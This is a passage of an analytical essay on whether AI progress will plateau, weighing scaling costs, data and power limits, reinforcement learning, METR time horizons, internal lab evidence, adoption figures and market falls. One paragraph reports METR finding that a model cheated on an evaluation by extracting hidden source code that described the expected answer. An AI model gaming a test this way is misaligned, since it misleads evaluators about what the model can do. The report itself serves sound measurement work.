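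A ten-year stall satisfies premise 3 only if the danger also passes within ten years. That could happen if governments used the time to build defences that would hold against better AI, but after progress resumed, people would be safe because of the defences rather than the stall. A sceptic who relies on the stall alone needs it to last closer to the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, and needs a reason why nobody would find a way past the obstacle in that time.

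## Limits on compute, data, power and money

A sceptic who expects a stall can point to the cost of scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes to predict the next word of a text and found that error fell smoothly as compute rose:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

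Error here measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before, not the share of questions it gets wrong. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, restates this scaling law in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* by defining accuracy as one divided by error. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling it takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. Even a 10% cut in error takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2 times as much. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and compute never gets cheaper. Four such cuts in a row would cost:

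| Error, compared with the first run | Compute, compared with the first run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $100 million |
| 90% | 8.2 | $820 million |
| 81% | 68 | $6.8 billion |
| 73% | 560 | $56 billion |
| 66% | 4,600 | $460 billion |

The last run would cost more than all AI investment in the United States in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts at $286 billion.

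Models improved enormously while the scaling law held. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay on reinforcement learning, Ord says each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. According to the law, that increase cuts error by only about a fifth. Yet GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent for a page, and GPT-4 could write working programs. Small drops in error can bring large gains in ability, so nobody can use the law to predict a ceiling on ability.

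The law also depends on how well developers use their compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but outperformed it with the same compute because it was trained on over four times as much text. They concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times more compute should use 10 times more of each.

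### What each input allows

Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chips became cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to offset this growth. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Five more years at that rate would bring it to $80 billion, and ten years to over $6 trillion, about a fifth of the American economy. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within a decade or so, even if investors stay enthusiastic.

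Chips and electricity could impose a limit sooner. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, according to Ord. If each drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, they would need 140 megawatts before cooling. Another hundredfold increase in compute, using the same kind of chip for the same number of weeks, would take 20 million chips and 14 gigawatts. That is nearly half the power capacity of all AI data centres, which is 29.6 gigawatts, or about the peak demand of New York State, according to AI Index figures in Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*. The true requirement would be lower, because newer chips do more work per watt and developers can train for longer, but it would still involve a great deal of construction. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Local opposition to data centres is also growing. *Stanford’s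 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

Developers can't increase the supply of text as easily as the supply of chips. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable text. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. That is 20 times the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, 20 times more text is enough for 400 times more compute, or slightly more than one more step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. After that, developers would need to reuse text, train on video or private records, or have models generate training data.

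### The "wall" of 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that AI had begun to hit such limits. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later he told a conference that pretraining would end because there is only one internet to draw training data from.

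The reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was very expensive but only a modest improvement. Ord agrees in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scaling of pretraining "stalled out".

But the models kept improving. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. As the company scaled up that training from o1 to its successor o3, scores on a mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88%. Other developers soon adopted the method, and AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, went from a 12% success rate on a test of ordinary computer tasks to about 66%. Despite the reports, there was no plateau, because developers who ran short of one input switched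 to another.

Getting past one limit doesn't guarantee that developers will get past the next, though. Scaling up reinforcement learning took unusually little compute because developers had hardly used any on it before, and they can't start from such a low level again.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can improve results by using more compute for this training or by letting the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it, which takes more inference compute.

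Ord compared the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to produce the gain that came from 100 times more inference compute. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

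Developers could afford to scale up reinforcement learning at first. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. xAI appeared to reach that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord calculates that a further millionfold increase from there would take five new data centres for every chip xAI had used, plus five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning is nearly over and that longer reasoning is the main way left to get more out of compute.

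Longer reasoning costs money at every use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides what a model costs to run on a task by the hours a person would need for it. At the limit of what it could do, o3 cost about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At its most efficient it cost $40, and some other models cost 40 cents. Ord found "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost rises as models take on longer tasks, though he suspected his prices for OpenAI's models were too high. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) adds that the consequences of longer reasoning depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or to help train further models.

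Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes two objections in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). First, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Second, Ord's estimate of 10,000 comes from a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers. In another study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope of a similar curve. If OpenAI's curve became twice as steep, reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference, and the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Epoch AI notes that the other study used far less compute, so the improvement may not carry over.

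The first objection only partly answers Ord, because falling prices make existing abilities cheaper, while a forecast of a stall is about new ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more direct answer. It found that the cost of frontier models relative to human labour had not risen from one model to the next. When it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what a person would cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending more on a larger task is not a sign of inefficiency. Similarly, a builder charges more for a house than for a shed, but not necessarily more per hour.

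Ord is probably right that developers cannot repeat the cheap early gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence that progress now depends on heavy spending is weaker. When he wrote about costs in December 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people a few hours. The reported length of such tasks has since reached something like a working week.

### Better algorithms

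All of these limits matter less if developers learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of error in pretraining had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer whose compute never grew would get the equivalent of eight times as much compute every two years, which is almost exactly the increase needed to cut error by 10%. If compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, the same cut would take about ten months. A complete freeze on compute would therefore slow progress to less than half that pace, but not stop it.

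In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that algorithms improve independently of compute. They start from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as compute grows, above all the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If they are right, a freeze on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to make up for it.

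Estimates for inference vary even more. The forum post *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites earlier Epoch AI figures in which prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of ability. Epoch AI has since called those figures less than ideal evidence, partly because they leave out models that reason at length. Prices also fall for reasons other than better algorithms, such as cheaper chips and stronger competition.

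### Whether more agents can make up the difference

AI might speed up the search for better algorithms by doing the research itself. Companies can already run thousands of agents at once. OpenAI says about 10,000 of them solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. A single agent would have to work for about a century to match that total time.

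Naam doubts that adding agents will help much with the hardest problems. If research output grew as the 0.5 power of the number of agents, doubling it would take four times as many agents. At the 0.1 power, it would take 1,024 times as many. He reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which corresponds to a power of about 0.1. By contrast, he says, one 2026 model of self-improving AI assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

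OpenAI's figures are suggestive, but the number of experiments may have risen slowly because chips were scarce, even if the agents had plenty of good ideas. Naam himself wants more data. His argument also concerns copies of today's models, and a better model could succeed where a billion of those copies fail.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* supports part of his case. Standard economic models assume that a society can use any amount of research effort at once, even if each addition helps less. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so forecasters also need to know how quickly people will get better at dividing up research. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research would probably lead to an explosion of new technology, but the timing is much less certain than the usual models imply.

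### How near the limits are

The strongest recent statement that scaling is in trouble is *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. The report, published in November 2026, concluded that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. According to Constantin, the panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way".

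The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It did not forecast a plateau. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) includes the takeaway that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. So the panel thinks one method is reaching its limits, which is a much weaker claim than premise 1.

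*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI time horizons. In its formula, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year while time horizons doubled every four months. If compute then grew only twofold a year, each doubling would take eight months. Going from tasks of one working week to tasks of more than a working year takes six doublings, so it would take four years instead of two.

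The paper applies the formula to OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending on compute up to 2030. The delays are longest for long tasks and high reliability, because models reach those milestones later and more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. The formula also implies that if compute stopped growing, time horizons would stop growing too. This implication fits Gundlach and colleagues' view of algorithms better than Ho and colleagues', and it makes the paper's forecast fairly pessimistic about progress.

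The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers a wider range of outcomes equally plausible by 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The experts had much of the same evidence about inputs as the AI100 panel, but did not think it narrowed the possibilities very far.

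### Slowing and stopping

Chips, electricity and money mainly limit how fast compute can grow. If a country cannot build power stations quickly enough, its developers can still train new models every year in the data centres they already have. Those models will be better than the old ones for as long as algorithms keep improving. A funding collapse could shut some data centres down, but someone else could then buy the chips cheaply. A shortage of text, by contrast, could completely halt one method, as seems to have nearly happened with pretraining. It would stop AI progress only if no other method could take over.

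General capability will stop rising only if compute stops growing and algorithms stop improving. This is most plausible if new algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, since a single shortage could then end both kinds of progress. Even then, chips would have to stop getting cheaper. If the price of compute halved every three years, a developer with a fixed budget could buy 8.2 times as much after about nine years, enough for another 10% cut in error.

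## Whether measured AI progress is slowing

Limits on data, chips and money might stop AI progress, but finding out whether it has stopped requires testing new models. In a plateau, new frontier models would do no better than old ones, even on tests that still leave room for improvement. Scores would keep rising in a slowdown, but each gain would take longer than the last.

Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, which is a standard test of AI ability, it can no longer show whether progress is continuing or has stalled. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly double every year. Starting from 50%, its score rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3, which looks like a plateau even though the odds are still doubling. A real stall at that point would also be invisible, because a model that scores 100% cannot score any higher. Researchers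 then switch to a harder test, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the scores from different tests aren't comparable, so they can't be joined into one long trend line.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR deals with this by ranking tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a person needs to do them. The method has four steps.

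1. METR collects software tasks, from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. AI models attempt the same tasks.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In the simplest curve relating a model's success to task length, the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success would then have odds of four to one, or 80%, on three-hour tasks. Its time horizon would be 12 hours or three hours depending on the success rate chosen, so a time horizon means little without that rate.

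*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates for several models. The models' release dates can be used to calculate roughly how quickly the horizon doubled.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
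| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

The numbers in the last column fall, but they would rise if progress were slowing. The trend also doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set in January, most of the new figures were within the old margins of error.

The last row is much less certain than the others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to locate its limit, so the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time would be about eight months at 5 hours and less than six weeks at 66 hours. The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, which is well over a year of progress at one doubling every four months, so a stall of several months could easily go unnoticed.

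Cheating by models makes progress even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers. A computer can score the tasks, mistakes rarely have consequences, and the work involves no colleagues or rivals. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust the graph's figures in hours, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If METR's testers all took three times as long as a typical professional, every horizon would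 be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with the length of the task.

In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI abilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". The reported horizon of a working week and models' failure to design a useful evaluation fit that description, since the tasks models still fail are increasingly ones that computers cannot score.

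The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, which has no maximum score. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Each further 1% gain in speed had cost people roughly $2,500. With up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best expenditure horizon was only $3,300. These models were still weak at open-ended research, but the newer ones were better at it than the older ones.

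### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses the problem of saturated tests by combining many benchmarks. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model a single score that fits its results across the benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it and scores stay on the same scale, provided enough models have taken both.

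The index shows no sign of flattening. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and that OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures come from different versions and periods, so the gap between them is weak evidence of an acceleration. But either figure would be unlikely if frontier models had stopped improving.

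Points on an index don't mean much by themselves. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, or grow about sevenfold in a year. At 16.4 points a year, it would grow nearly tenfold.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence against a slowdown comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined its confidential records on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes their findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to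 2.8. Overall, METR thought the rate of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic expanding its training compute faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. If that share is right, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. So the estimate doesn't suggest that progress would be slowing without that help.

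The result surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, METR (2026) had asked whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, but it had only five test tasks and ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5. Thezvi says the estimate published with that model was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

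Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae says that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive. Naam says much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

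Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the choice of models and tests. Thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the rise at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic could therefore have sped up on its own index while the frontier as a whole continued at roughly its old pace. But these objections mostly concern whether progress sped up, and a plateau would require it to slow a great deal.

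METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress within twelve months, including shortages of data and compute, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

The data on real work that Naam cites are the best evidence that the charts are misleading. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The benchmark-based horizons he gets by converting ECI scores to METR's scale are 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google (roughly six hours). AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, overstated the length of real tasks that agents can handle more than a hundredfold.

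Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who may be new to a problem, whereas a company's researcher already knows the code. Naam accepts an estimate that such a researcher could be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about three or four. His nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Newer models are presumably better, so the true gap is probably larger than 15 times, but nobody has measured it directly.

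Other evidence supports Naam's view of how capable the models are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her workplace, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

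In its November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

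Both rows of the table rise steeply, which does not look like a plateau. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the gain may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Researchers might have learned to delegate tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate progress. They might equally have trusted better agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of it. Researchers were also using far more AI, and the median user's daily cost rose from $1,500 to $2,400 between September and October alone. Some of the extra success may therefore have come from spending more on each task.

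### A lower level or slower growth

A 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons doesn't by itself mean that progress on real work is slow. If both horizons double every 4.3 months, the gap stays at 33 and real work lags the benchmarks by five doublings, or less than two years. Progress on real work is slower only if the gap widens, which Naam claims is happening. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict.

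OpenAI's published success rates give a more mixed picture. They can be used to estimate how long a task agents can complete, by treating 2.8 hours as typical of the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours as typical of the longer ones, then fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two results. The length of task that agents complete half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. It doubles roughly every five months, only slightly slower than the benchmarks suggest. The length they complete 80% of the time grows by only about 30% over the same period. The calculation is crude, especially at 80%, where it extends the curve to tasks of a few minutes using data on tasks of two hours or more. But it suggests that Naam could be right about reliable work but not about AI progress in general.

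The difference could be partly due to failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. If one request in ten is too vague to fulfil or depends on a broken tool, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases and found that his conclusions hardly changed. Even so, a few impossible tasks can greatly affect a measure of reliability, and a few months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

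Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doesn't claim to have found a plateau either. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. He disputes the idea that AI will improve itself in an accelerating loop, which he thinks would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A weaker loop would die out, like the shrinking gains Chalmers describes, but researchers could still improve AI in the ordinary way.

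The evidence therefore counts against a plateau as of late 2026. It suggests that AI is less able at messy work than the benchmarks imply, and it leaves open whether reliability on such work is growing more slowly. A sceptic can accept this and still forecast that the stall in premise 1 will begin later, but L would then be higher than anything measured so far.

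## Adoption slowdowns, investment busts and pauses

News reports that AI is stalling are often about adoption (how widely people use it) or investment (how much money companies put into it). A plateau, by contrast, is a lasting halt in the improvement of capability, meaning what the best systems can do.

Adoption, investment and capability can each fall while the other two rise. In the summer of 2025, the share of large American firms using AI fell from nearly 14% to about 12%, according to Census Bureau figures charted by Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. In the same months, OpenAI released GPT-5, the best model METR had tested, and technology companies kept raising their spending on data centres. Investment in internet companies collapsed after 2000, but the internet kept improving and more people used it. Capability fell in passenger aircraft, the OECD's comparison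 for a stall in AI, when Concorde retired in 2003 and their top speed dropped by more than half. Airlines kept buying planes, and passenger numbers rose from under 2 billion that year to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The main American statistic on AI adoption comes from a Census Bureau survey of businesses, conducted every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed (2026) reports that the figure for the second quarter was just over 21%, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. Adoption is growing steadily, but much more slowly than model capabilities.

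These numbers aren't directly comparable with older ones because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that writes its job adverts with a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Adoption was about 9% in mid-2025 under the old wording, so joining the two series would make it look as if adoption had roughly doubled in six months.

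The survey also counts a bakery and a supermarket chain as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when larger employers counted for more. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. A journalist could accurately report any of these numbers as the share of America that uses AI.

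Using AI is also different from profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August, found that more large firms were expanding their use of AI agents than a year earlier, but that the share of firms reporting any effect on profit had hardly changed, at a little under 40%. This is disappointing for people selling AI, but it doesn't show whether the benefits have grown, because the share would stay the same even if the firms that already benefited were now benefiting twice as much.

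*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the source of the best-known figure about failure, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. Its data imply that 75% do. The researchers reviewed over 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production, so only a quarter of those that ran a pilot got a tool into production. Many more organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots.

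The sample was small and not random, and the researchers looked for a measurable effect within about six months. Their evidence supports the modest claim that many companies in early 2025 struggled to fit specialised AI tools into their work. It can't establish a failure rate for AI as a whole, and it doesn't cover models released later.

### Why productivity lags behind invention

A useful invention can take decades to affect productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work. The economic historian Paul David described the classic case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft, so they gained little.

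The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings that were cheaper to build and easier to move materials through. But this required a new factory, and few owners wanted to tear down one that still worked. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. By 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly during the 1920s.

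Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain part of such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies first spend time and money retraining staff and redesigning their work. Statisticians record most of this as a cost because it produces no measurable output until later, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

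The lack of a visible AI effect in national statistics, which the AI100 panel also noted, is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, but it will become stronger evidence if it lasts. An AI that could do a whole job the way a human employee does would require much less reorganisation than electric motors did, so its effects should appear sooner. If they still haven't appeared in ten years, claims that such an AI exists will be hard to believe.

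The lag also means that a productivity boom wouldn't disprove a plateau. If electric motors had stopped improving in 1900, factory owners would still have seen gains for decades.

### Busts with and without technical failure

The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon's share price fell by more than 90%, but its sales grew by about 42% from 2000 to 2002. The proportion of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about 60% in 2003, according to the Pew Research Center. The technology worked, but investors had been wrong about which companies would make money and how soon.

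The "AI winters", two periods when funding for AI research dried up, were different. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The government cut most of its support, and American funders became more sceptical. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied thousands of hand-written rules to problems such as configuring a computer order. The programs failed on cases their rules didn't cover and were expensive to maintain. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, partly because ordinary machines had become good enough to run them.

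In both winters, funders withdrew largely because the systems had disappointed people who tried to use them, so a sceptic is right to cite them as cases where a funding collapse was a sign of technical trouble. Some research continued, though. In 1989, early in the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and that network was an ancestor of present-day image recognition. Historians usually date each winter to less than a decade, which is far too short for premise 3.

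When investment falls, it therefore helps to know whether the technology had already disappointed its users, and whether that was the reason investors left.

### The market fall of November 2026

American share prices reached a record on 6 October 2026, but by the end of the month investors were worrying about the cost of AI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies might spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure that year. On 5 November, just after the Democrats gained seats in Congress, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (International Business Times UK, 2026) attributes the fall to interest rates, debt and fears that states would restrict data centres. That same week, the chipmaker AMD had announced that its data-centre sales had more than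 doubled.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. The next day its shares fell 9.1%, Nvidia's fell 13.8% and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. By then the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was over 10% below its record high. One fund manager said Nvidia had just reported perhaps one of the greatest quarters in corporate history.

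On the day of that fall, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified the result the next day. In its account of an earlier result, Anthropic says that Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis when asked. One proof doesn't establish a general trend, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but this one was an odd result for a month when AI was supposedly in trouble.

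The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) links the November fall to the elections, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and circular financing. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products, so sales look stronger than outside demand. All of these could have lowered share prices while models kept improving. Share prices reflect expected profits, and AI companies could lose profits because rivals' models had become better and cheaper.

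By 1 December, the S&P 500 had recovered from more than 11% below its record to 5.3% below, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). AI shares then fell again and wiped out the week's gain, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). It is too early to know whether a long bust began in November.

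### How a bust could slow AI

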